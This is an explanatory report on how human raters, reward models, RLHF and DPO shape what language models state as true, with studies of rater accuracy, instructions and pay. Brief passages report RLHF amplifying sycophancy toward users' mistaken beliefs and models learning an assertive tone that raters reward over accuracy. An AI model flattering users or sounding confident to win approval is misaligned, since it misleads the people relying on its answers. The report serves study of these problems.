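# Human raters in post-training: how fine-tuning and preference data shape what a language model treats as true

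## What happens to a language model after pretraining, and where do people come in?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is usually a word or part of a word. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of writing. All later training is called post-training, and people take a direct part in it by writing example answers and judging which of several answers is better. Research papers call these people labellers, annotators or contractors; this report calls them all raters. Most of the facts a model can produce come from pretraining, but post-training strongly affects which of them appear in its answers, and in what tone.

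### Pretraining and the base model

Pretraining produces a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, uses an unfinished sentence about the president of the United States in 2006 to show how a base model behaves. *Lecture 1*, from the course that accompanies the book, prints the continuation by Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta. The model named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The lecture calls a base model "glorified autocomplete" and says it is usually trained on between 5 and 50 trillion tokens or more.

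The base model could therefore produce the president's name before any rater had seen an answer, but it did not reliably answer a question and then stop. Given the full question, "Who was president of the United States in 2006?", it might answer, or it might add four more questions in the style of a quiz, since both patterns occur in its training text.

A pretrained model's probabilities also follow its training text, errors included. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer may want the model to have information about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers. Pretraining alone cannot separate the two, because it trains the model to predict text, and a false sentence that many people write is a good prediction.

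### Supervised fine-tuning

Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for much of what followed. The OpenAI team started from the base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. For SFT, the contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 training prompts, some from customers and some they had written themselves. The team named the resulting models InstructGPT.

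In SFT, the model still learns to predict the next token, but the tokens now come from an answer that somebody wrote as an example of good behaviour. For the question about 2006, a contractor might write, "George W. Bush, who was then in his second term." After thousands of such examples, the model responds to a question with an answer and then stops.

Imitating written examples teaches a model little about which departures from them would be harmless and which would be serious, because each example shows one acceptable answer and no rejected one. People can also judge answers more easily than they can write them. A rater who could not write a good explanation of a legal doctrine may still be able to pick the better of two, and Rafailov and colleagues give this as a reason developers moved from example answers to comparisons.

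### How raters compare two answers

Suppose a developer puts the question about 2006 to the fine-tuned model twice. The two answers can differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. Answer A is "George W. Bush, who was then in his second term." Answer B is "George W. Bush, who was then in his first term." A is correct, since Bush's second term began in January 2005. A rater sees both answers and records a choice. The two answers and the rater's recorded choice make up a preference pair.

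Developers record a rater's choice in different ways. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no tie option, which Anthropic used in early work on its Claude models. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Before training, developers commonly reduce each pair to one bit that records which answer was chosen and which was rejected. The record is then the same whether the rater rejected an answer because it was false or because it was clumsily phrased.

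Raters also compare only the answers a model produces. Developers prefer to collect comparisons on answers from the model in training, or a closely related one, because models write differently and comparisons are most useful on the kind of text the model will generate in the next round of training. If both answers are wrong, the rater still picks one. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often better than the alternative without being correct in any absolute sense.

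### Fitting the reward model

Comparisons are slow and expensive, and training needs scores for far more answers than people could read. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. Ouyang and colleagues started with a fine-tuned language model, removed its final layer, which produces token probabilities, and trained the model to output a score instead.

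The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, and the larger the gap between the scores, the closer the probability comes to certainty. Because only the gap matters, adding ten to every score would not change any prediction. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

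Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If 70% of raters prefer A, the answer with "second term", a gap of zero between A's score and B's gives an average of 0.69. A gap of 3 predicts that 95% of raters choose A, and the average rises to 0.95 because each of the 30% of choices that went to B adds a large term. The average is lowest, at 0.61, when the predicted share equals the observed share, which happens at a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

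A split of this size is plausible. The contractors who produced the training data for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A reward model must also score answers that no rater has seen, so it relies on whatever features the chosen answers tended to share. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of the raters who had supplied their training data, and 69.6% accurate for a separate group of raters.

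The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has a worth on a single scale and that raters' choices are noisy measurements of it. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists reasons to doubt this. Preferences shift over time and with the framing of the comparison. On complicated material they can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. The score also compresses honesty, helpfulness, tone, length, format and the rater's psychology and culture into one number.

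### Training the model against the reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the raters' judgement influenced it only through the reward model.

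Left to chase the score alone, the language model would drift towards odd text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or would collapse onto one high-scoring answer. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a mathematical study of why models come to agree with users' mistaken beliefs, write the quantity to maximise in this form:

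average reward − (1/β) × divergence of the new model from the starting model

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute it, take each answer, find the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and average over the answers that the new model gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets the optimisation pressure: a larger β makes the penalty cheaper and lets training push harder towards high reward. (Rafailov and colleagues, like Lambert, multiply the penalty by β instead of dividing by it, so in their formulas a larger β holds the model closer to its start.)

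At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one answer to another can gain nothing. That holds only if reward minus (1/β) × ln(new probability / old probability) comes to the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives the solution:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × r)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

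For the question about 2006, suppose that the fine-tuned model gave A and B equally often and gave no other answer, so the odds of A against B were 1 to 1. Training multiplies these odds by exp(0.85β). At β = 1 the factor is 7/3, and the model gives A 70% of the time, the same as the share of raters who preferred it. At β = 3 the factor is (7/3)³, about 12.7, and the model gives A about 93% of the time. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, but under the stronger pressure the model nearly always gives an answer that three in ten raters did not prefer.

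The objective also explains why the model stops at 70% when β = 1. If B scores 0 and A scores 0.85, a model that always gives A has an average score of 0.85 and a divergence penalty of 0.69, for a net score of about 0.15. The 50/50 starting model averages 0.42 with no penalty. At 70%, the model averages 0.59 with a penalty of 0.08, and its net score of 0.51 is the highest possible.

The starting model matters as much as the reward. The table applies the same reward gap to models that began with different habits.

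| Share of answer A before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 3 | After, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 93% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 21% | 59% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.3% | 83% |

These figures describe an ideal optimum, which real training algorithms only approximate. Rare answers do worse than the bottom row suggests, because an answer that the model never generates during training never receives a score. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, showed this by rewarding models for producing one exact line from a film. A model that began with about a 3.5% chance of producing the line learned to do so after some 40 steps without progress, while a smaller model that began at about 0.5% failed entirely. They also found that a reward with partial credit for near misses can teach a model behaviour it almost never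 showed before. Their reward was an automatic check rather than a human preference, but in both cases the model must generate an answer before it can be scored. For facts, preference training therefore mostly shifts probability among answers that the model was already liable to give.

### Direct preference optimisation and later recipes

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. They turned the solution above around. If training against a reward leads to known probabilities, then the probabilities imply the reward: r equals (1/β) × ln(new probability / old probability), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores, so the constant cancels, and the formula becomes

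P(A preferred to B) = σ( (1/β) × [ ln(new P(A) / old P(A)) − ln(new P(B) / old P(B)) ] )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model itself until this expression fits the recorded choices. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. In the running example, the best fit at β = 3 is again 93% for A. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues found that it did at least as well on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The raters' choices serve the same purpose in both methods.

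Lambert traces how post-training recipes grew from the three steps of InstructGPT to Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024 with about a million example answers, most of them written by other models, and about a million preference pairs. By 2026, leading developers ran many rounds of training, and several trained specialist models and then merged their skills into one model. AI judges now supply part of the preference data, and automatic checks supply rewards in areas such as mathematics. Developers have not disclosed how much of the preference data behind the newest models still comes from people.

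### Where truth enters

None of these formulas contains a term for truth. Suppose most raters misremember when Bush won re-election, and 70% of them prefer B, the answer with "first term". The reward gap is again 0.85, now in B's favour, and at β = 3 the model gives the false answer about 93% of the time, even though every step has worked as designed. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that if a reward is supposed to track correctness directly, as a proof checker does, a bias towards wrong answers is a fault in the checker, whereas a reward fitted to preferences reproduces whatever bias the raters had.

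Truth therefore affects preference training only to the extent that raters recognise it and base their choice on it. Often they do, and training amplifies their preference for accuracy as it would any other. But accuracy competes with everything else that makes an answer attractive. In an illustration from Lambert's *Lecture 8*, a rater prefers a longer answer to the bare "Paris". The longer answer mentions the Eiffel Tower and claims that the city has been the capital since 987. The record shows which answer the rater chose, but not whether anyone checked the date.

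### Three senses of "treats as true"

Saying that a model treats something as true can mean three things. The first and simplest is what it states, such as whether it answers "second term" or "first term" when asked about 2006. The second is its confidence, which shows in wording such as "certainly" or "I think" and in the probability it gives an answer. Researchers call a model well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The third is internal representation, meaning what the activity inside the network encodes about a statement. Researchers look for this with probes, simple classifiers that they train on the network's internal states to tell true statements from false ones.

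Ouyang and colleagues set out to measure honesty. An honest answer matches what the speaker believes, whether or not the belief is true, and they saw no way to infer the beliefs of what they called "a big black box". They instead measured whether the model's statements were true, and warned that this captured only a small part of what truthfulness means.

The running example shows why evidence of one kind does not settle the others. A model that answers "second term" 93% of the time is right in most of its answers. But the 93% is a poor guide to how likely the answer is to be right, because it came from a 70% majority and a choice of β. If the majority had gone the other way, the model would have answered "first term" 93% of the time. The training objective also scores only the output text, so training might overwrite whatever the network encodes internally about Bush's terms, or leave it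 intact and change only how the network turns it into an answer. An observer could not tell which had happened from the answers alone.

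## Who are the raters, and what are they told about accuracy?

AI developers usually hire raters through outside firms, and few of those raters are allowed to speak publicly about the work. Much of what outsiders know therefore comes from leaked instructions and anonymous interviews. These details matter for what a model treats as true because raters' choices depend on who they are, what they are told to look for and how much time they have.

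### A rating task in 2026

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, describes a programme in which hundreds of contractors read real conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads what the user typed, and summarises what the user seems to want. The contractor then rates and critiques a set of answers ChatGPT generated.

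Contractors on Project Lily sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where the person may live. The summary is partly a guess, since the contractor cannot ask the user anything, but it affects which answer counts as correct. If someone in Brazil asks who was president in 2006, "George W. Bush" names a man who held that office in the United States, but the user probably wanted Lula.

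In one of the guides that Cox saw, OpenAI asks for "helpful and accurate assistance" in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which drew on Cox's reporting, contractors check for condescension, emojis, flattery and stock AI phrasing, but on accuracy they only flag obvious mistakes. The outlet inferred that other teams handle accuracy.

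A wrong answer can easily pass a check for obvious mistakes. Few people would know without looking it up that Bush was in his second term in 2006, so a contractor who followed this rule might choose between "first term" and "second term" based on tone. The work pays more than $50 an hour. One reviewer called it "very rote" and said the rules keep shifting and often conflict. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it uses human review to improve its models.

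### Raters who use AI to do the work

A week later, Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using a chatbot to do the work. Some of these projects involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor said that dismissals for this happen "all the time", and another shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a firm that supplies contractors to OpenAI, said that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it removes anyone it catches doing so. These accounts come from a handful of people, so they show that the practice exists but not how common it is.

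Some contractors review the work of others, partly to catch AI use. They may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They also may not use AI detectors, because they are told these are unreliable. Instead, they look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and tasks finished suspiciously fast. The first two clues appear only in written critiques, so speed is the main sign when a rater just chooses between answer A and answer B.

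Developers collect human ratings partly to correct the model's mistakes, but when raters rely on a chatbot, it may make the same mistakes. Suppose ChatGPT tends to place 2006 in Bush's first term. A rater pastes two answers, one with this error, into a chatbot that makes the same error, and copies the chatbot's choice. The false answer is then recorded as the one a human preferred, and training makes ChatGPT more likely to repeat it.

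The size of the effect depends on how many raters copy the same mistake. In the earlier example, 70% of raters preferred the correct answer, and training at β = 3 led the model to give it about 93% of the time. If a fifth of the raters instead copied a chatbot that always chose the wrong answer, only 56% would choose the correct one, and the trained model would give it about 67% of the time. If more than about 29% of raters copied the chatbot, most raters would choose the wrong answer, and the trained model would give it even more often than they chose it.

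Random ratings do less damage. If a fifth of the raters picked at random, the correct answer would keep 66% of the choices, and the trained model would give it about 88% of the time. Random choices narrow the majority but do not, on average, reverse it. A contractor told Cox that they either choose at random or deliberately pick the worst answer. Deliberately picking the worst answer acts like the copied mistake, because it pushes the ratings in one direction.

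Some evidence suggests that AI judgements differ systematically from human ones. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) examined peer reviews from a recent AI conference, 21% of which were AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave scores a full point higher on average than human reviews and placed less weight on the clarity and significance of the research. Reviewing a paper is a different task from rating a chatbot's answer, and a higher score is not necessarily less accurate. Still, the finding suggests that a person who delegates a judgement to a chatbot may submit a different judgement from the one they would have made themselves.

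### How OpenAI recruited and instructed the InstructGPT raters

Developers rarely publish their rating instructions. Lambert describes them as intricate documents, full of corner cases and priorities, that the developer and the data vendor agree on before collection begins. He cites the InstructGPT instructions as a popular example, and they remain useful because the accompanying paper also describes the raters who followed them.

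Ouyang and colleagues recruited contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. To screen candidates, they compared the candidates' judgements with their own on which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. They also graded example answers the candidates wrote and asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers aimed for about 75% agreement with their own judgements and a score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers. The screening did not separately test factual knowledge.

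Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey about themselves. The largest groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. About three quarters were under 35, and almost nine in ten had an undergraduate or master's degree, though none had a doctorate.

The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 73% of the time, and a second group, whom Ouyang and colleagues hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The team considered these rates high for such a complex task, and researchers on an earlier summarisation project had agreed with each other at a similar rate. But high agreement doesn't show that raters are accurate, since two raters with the same misconception also agree. To save money, the team had only one contractor judge most comparisons, so there was usually no second rater to catch a mistake.

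The instructions ranked the team's criteria differently at different stages. While contractors produced the training data, they were to treat helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion, above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, the team reversed the order and asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Ouyang and colleagues explained that doing the same in training would have required difficult decisions, particularly about when a model should refuse a request, which they left to future work. The reward model therefore learned from choices made under one standard, while the evaluations applied another. (How truthful the resulting models were is a matter for a later section.)

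Even in the final evaluations, contractors were told to prefer a slightly less truthful answer if it was much more helpful and the question was not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. Suppose a user asks the question about 2006 and requests background. One answer gives only "George W. Bush", and another adds a clear account of his presidency but gets one date wrong. A contractor could correctly follow the instructions and choose the second answer.

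### What counts as a correct answer

In the InstructGPT instructions, a truthful answer "contains accurate information, and doesn't mislead the user". An answer can therefore fail without making a direct false claim. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, replying that the reason is "not totally clear" fails under the instructions because it doesn't correct the false premise. For summaries, the standard is instead that an answer must not add details missing from the source text. A summary of a mistaken article could meet that standard and still repeat the article's mistakes.

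These instructions are stricter than the reported practice on Project Lily, where a contractor flags only obvious errors. Neither provides a procedure for determining whether a claim is true. The excerpt that Ouyang and colleagues printed contains no instruction to look claims up, no list of acceptable sources and no rule for claims that contractors cannot settle, beyond advice to use their best judgement.

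Instructions can also affect a model in ways their writers did not intend. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to reward epistemic humility, or honest admissions of uncertainty. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions that had one clear answer, and the researchers suspected this was partly because the instruction led contractors to reward hedged answers, which trained the reward model to do the same.

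OpenAI now publishes its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave. Contractors score particular answers using a rater's guide, and outsiders have seen the Project Lily guides only through leaks. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it, so independent researchers cannot compare the instructions with the choices raters made under them.

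### Subjects that raters do not know

Ouyang and colleagues generally told contractors to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for, although some used a translation service to judge simple prompts in languages they did not speak. Google's contractors, who work for the Hitachi-owned outsourcing company GlobalLogic, assess answers from Google's Gemini models for qualities that include truthfulness. They too could once skip questions outside their expertise. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a contractor without a scientific background who could skip a specialised question about cardiology.

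That changed in December 2024, according to internal guidance obtained by the news site TechCrunch. Android Authority quotes the new instruction, which told contractors not to skip prompts that need specialised knowledge. They should instead "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the field. According to Kowatek's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini’s AI answers*, they could now skip prompts only if the content was harmful or a large part of the information was missing.

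The new rule may be reasonable. A person with no medical training can tell whether an answer about heart rhythm addresses the question, contradicts itself or is unreadable, and Google could give less weight to ratings that carry a note. But if Google discards the notes and records only which answer each rater chose, it can't distinguish a layperson's preference for the clearer explanation from a cardiologist's preference for the correct one.

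### Time and pay

Raters often have little time to check facts. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* combined a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. Some employers give workers an estimated time for each task, and more than half of the workers given estimates felt they were often too short to complete the task accurately. In the survey, 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks they had not been adequately trained for. The median wage was $15 an hour. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time when no tasks were available.

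The union conducted the study with TechEquity, an advocacy group, and both campaign for better working conditions. Workers with grievances may also be more likely to answer a union's survey. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about US data workers as a whole, who also include people rating search results and other products. They are better evidence that some workers think their time limits are too short for accurate work. The survey did not measure how many errors workers made.

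An employer's survey can have the opposite weakness. When Ouyang and colleagues surveyed their contractors, 17 of the 19 who replied agreed that the pay was fair, and none disagreed. The survey was anonymous, but OpenAI was the client and wrote the questions. The two surveys also cover different kinds of work, since Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small to stay in close contact with contractors and answer questions in a shared chat room.

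Press reports support the union's account of pressure on lower-paid raters. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarised a Bloomberg investigation into contractors who reviewed answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, very quickly for as little as $14 an hour. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that GlobalLogic's US raters earn $16 to $21 an hour. One rater in the article described editing material on bladder cancer while imagining a newly diagnosed person searching for it.

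### From general raters to specialists

By 2026, developers were also paying much more for people with professional knowledge. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that brokers such as Mercor and Surge recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists for AI companies, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. It describes the work as insecure even for the best qualified.

Pay varies widely within a single field. *The AI Training Rate Card*, which the job board AITraining.jobs compiled from platforms' public listings, compares the median hourly rates that platforms advertised between 7 November and 4 December 2026.

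| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 | 15 |
| Law | $141 | $20 | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 | 18 |

Part of the spread in pay reflects hiring in countries with different wages. But even among roles open to US residents in law, medicine and finance, one platform advertised a median of $300 an hour and another $24. These advertised rates do not account for unpaid waiting time, and they cover many kinds of AI training work, not only comparing answers.

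Some specialists now write the tasks themselves. OpenAI's Project Stagecraft, which runs through the data company Handshake AI, uses 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers from occupations ranging from livestock farming to flying aircraft, according to Digital Today. They write requests like those they would give a colleague. In one example from the training guide, a financial manager at a theatre needs a payroll spreadsheet for local musicians, based on an excerpt from their union agreement. Somebody who has done that job can check the spreadsheet against the agreement line by line, which is a firmer test than asking which of two answers reads better. Business News Orange County (2026) reports that Handshake reviews the freelancers' material twice, once with an industry expert, before OpenAI conducts a third review. By contrast, a single contractor judged most of InstructGPT's comparisons.

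Raters' qualifications help only when they match the subject of the question. GlobalLogic required its "super raters" on Google's products to have a master's degree or a doctorate, according to Slashdot's summary of a September 2025 WIRED report. Many were writers and teachers, whose degrees would not help them judge an answer about cardiology.

WIRED also saw internal documents suggesting that GlobalLogic was using human ratings to train a system that would rate answers automatically. Google has said that raters' work helps it measure its systems but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models". Both accounts could be accurate. If Google used the automatic rater to train Gemini, human raters' mistakes could reach the model indirectly, even if none of their ratings were in its training data.

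## How well can raters tell true answers from false ones?

Raters' mistakes can reach a model by several routes, so their error rate matters. To estimate it, researchers show raters answers already established as true or false and count how often the raters' verdicts match. This measures how well people find errors when asked to look for them. In most preference tasks, raters only pick the better answer, so the effect of an error in an answer also depends on how much it lowers their opinion of the whole answer.

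### How much a factual error costs an answer

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared the errors in a text with the overall score people gave it. They collected 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions), most written by four language models and the rest by people. One group of crowdworkers answered ten yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it contained a factual error or refused a reasonable request. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The two groups made 4,440 annotations, including quality checks.

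The researchers then predicted the scores from the errors:

predicted score = baseline − (w₁ × error₁ + … + w₁₀ × error₁₀)

An error counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, so each weight w is the number of points that the error takes off. Lasso regression fitted the weights by minimising the squared prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. The penalty reduces weak weights to exactly zero. Six of the ten weights remained nonzero, and the other four belonged to the rarest errors. Refusal had the largest weight. Factual errors, and details that contradicted the user's request, had much smaller weights.

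The scorers may have missed factual errors, so the low weight on these errors does not prove that people care little about truth. The people marking the errors may have missed some too. Hosking and colleagues measured agreement among the markers with Gwet's AC1, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement was 0.94 for refusals but 0.64 for factual errors. Regression tends to underestimate the effect of anything measured unreliably, so measurement error may explain part of the gap between the weights for refusals and factual errors.

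Hosking and colleagues also planted some answers that belonged to a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant, but their facts were as accurate as before, and the instructions told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in the misplaced answers. The researchers suspect that people first form an opinion of the whole answer, which then affects how they judge the details. Overall scores also tracked the errors more closely when people had gone through the error checklist beforehand.

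### Assertive answers

In a second experiment, the researchers generated 1,500 answers. To vary the style, they gave the model hidden instructions to be cautious and uncertain, to be authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. Separate groups of crowdworkers scored quality, marked errors and rated how assertive each answer was. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which the crowdworkers found a factual error and the share in which the researchers did, excluding refusals.

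| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found fewer errors than the researchers in every row and ranked the styles in the opposite order. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, yet crowdworkers marked errors in them most often. Crowdworkers found errors at similar rates in simple and complex answers (5.1% and 4.4%), while the researchers found 25.0% and 18.6%.

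Answers that seemed more assertive to raters also tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This could be because raters like an assertive tone or because good answers sound more assertive to them. Either way, a reward model trained on such scores could learn to favour an assertive tone over hedging.

The study's "experts" were its own authors, who knew the hypothesis and could recognise the tone of what they were checking. Their 300 examples covered five styles, with about 60 answers per style, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is only a handful of errors. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers is much larger and harder to attribute to chance. The models date from 2023, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

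The evidence that RLHF itself makes models more assertive is weaker still, and Hosking and colleagues call it preliminary. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of perceived quality. But the two models differ in size and training data, Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. A proper experiment would train the same base model with and without RLHF.

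### What checking costs

The crowdworkers who marked errors had instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour. The typical worker therefore spent less than three minutes checking two answers for every type of error on the list.

Proper checking takes far longer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), people researched single sentences on the web and averaged about 25 an hour, or 2.4 minutes each. At that pace, checking a pair of ten-sentence answers would take 48 minutes.

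Raters can judge fluency, length and tone in seconds. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, scores rose with length until the text began to repeat itself. A medical study suggests that a readable style can make even inaccurate answers seem trustworthy. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 300 members of the public answers to patients' questions, some by doctors and some by a language model. Participants found the model's answers easier to understand. They rated even those that physicians had judged low in accuracy about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. Physicians had marked some of these low-accuracy answers only as doubtful, so not all of them were false.

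### Non-specialists with a search engine

Jain and colleagues provide the most useful figures for ordinary raters, because they used 1,918 sentences from realistic Gemini answers and let people search. The 475 participants had no particular training in fact-checking. Individually, they matched the reference verdict 75.1% of the time, while an AI system that searched the web scored 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, it scored 60.5% and the majority vote of the human raters scored 71.3%. The reference verdicts came from other, more careful human raters, who may also have made mistakes.

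Majority voting, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, raised human accuracy across all the sentences to 80.6%. If raters erred independently and every sentence were equally hard, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. The shortfall implies that many raters went wrong on the same sentences, so voting does not cancel out their errors, just as it would not cancel out errors copied from a chatbot.

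With practice, individual accuracy without AI help rose to 82.7% in a later round with the same pool of participants. People also worked more slowly in that round, averaging 13 sentences an hour across all its experiments, including some that provided AI help. The extra time may explain some of the improvement.

Two smaller checks found that annotators both miss errors and report false ones. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent with their source texts and found inconsistencies in 128, using a language model to suggest candidates. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reviewed 108 error marks from crowdworkers who had passed a qualification task and found only 45.3% of the marks correct.

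### Specialists in their own fields

Specialists also struggle to tell true claims from false ones. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) had PhD students check claims in long research reports that AI agents had written in answer to the students' own questions. Each student had published in the relevant field and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The researchers mixed in 143 hidden test claims whose correct verdicts they already knew. The students knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them. Without AI help, they judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, despite reporting high confidence.

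Of the 143 claims, 120 contained a planted error, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. The students' score corresponds to 87 correct verdicts, which means they caught at most 87 of the 120 errors and possibly as few as 64. The planted errors imitated real failures, such as a dropped qualification or a citation to the wrong paper, but they were far more common than in an ordinary report. The result is therefore better evidence of how often specialists overlook subtle errors than of their accuracy on a typical page.

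The students seem to have had more trouble finding the evidence than understanding it. When Huang and colleagues later showed them how each hidden claim had been made, the students agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts. Their accuracy also rose to 90.9% over three rounds in which they reviewed AI systems' verdicts and reasons, although they were seeing the same claims again and had more time. A single difficult claim could take hours. In a pilot, even a specialist in a neighbouring topic worked more slowly and made more mistakes. Second raters who knew the topic less well often deferred to the first rater, which raised agreement but not accuracy.

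Physics specialists disagreed with each other even when they had a reference solution. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), PhD students reviewed answers that an earlier grading had rejected and decided whether to blame the question or its solution, the grader, or the model. Two students reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed on 56, or 29%. Most disagreements were over whether to blame the question or the grader. In 22 cases, one student blamed the model and the other did not.

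Specialist time is expensive. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports more than 500 hours of human work to mark solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) offered experts $250 an hour to judge answers about text and images, and still had trouble getting them to agree. Agreement improved when the experts had instructions to concentrate on major errors and omissions. This probably makes verdicts more consistent, but it also lets small errors through.

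### Citations as a shortcut

Many current models search the web and cite their sources, which should make their answers easier to check if somebody opens the citations. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one of ten specialists judging answers to scholarly questions set out to check whether the citations were correct. The others came across wrong ones by accident.

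Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, found a similar pattern in about 12,000 votes from users of a public website that shows two answers side by side. They added features of the answers to a Bradley-Terry model, in which a positive coefficient means that answers with more of a feature won more often. The coefficient was 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. In a smaller sample, they used a language model to check whether each cited page supported its claim. Irrelevant citations had nearly as large a coefficient (0.273) as supporting ones (0.285). These are correlations, and the voters were users with their own questions rather than paid raters.

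Researchers who could open the sources behaved differently from the website's users. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions. Length had no significant effect on which answer won, and answers with more citations won slightly less often. In a second set of only 169 comparisons, longer answers had an advantage, but the judges penalised answers whose in-text citations did not match the reference list. Expertise may explain the difference from the website's users, although the questions and models differed too.

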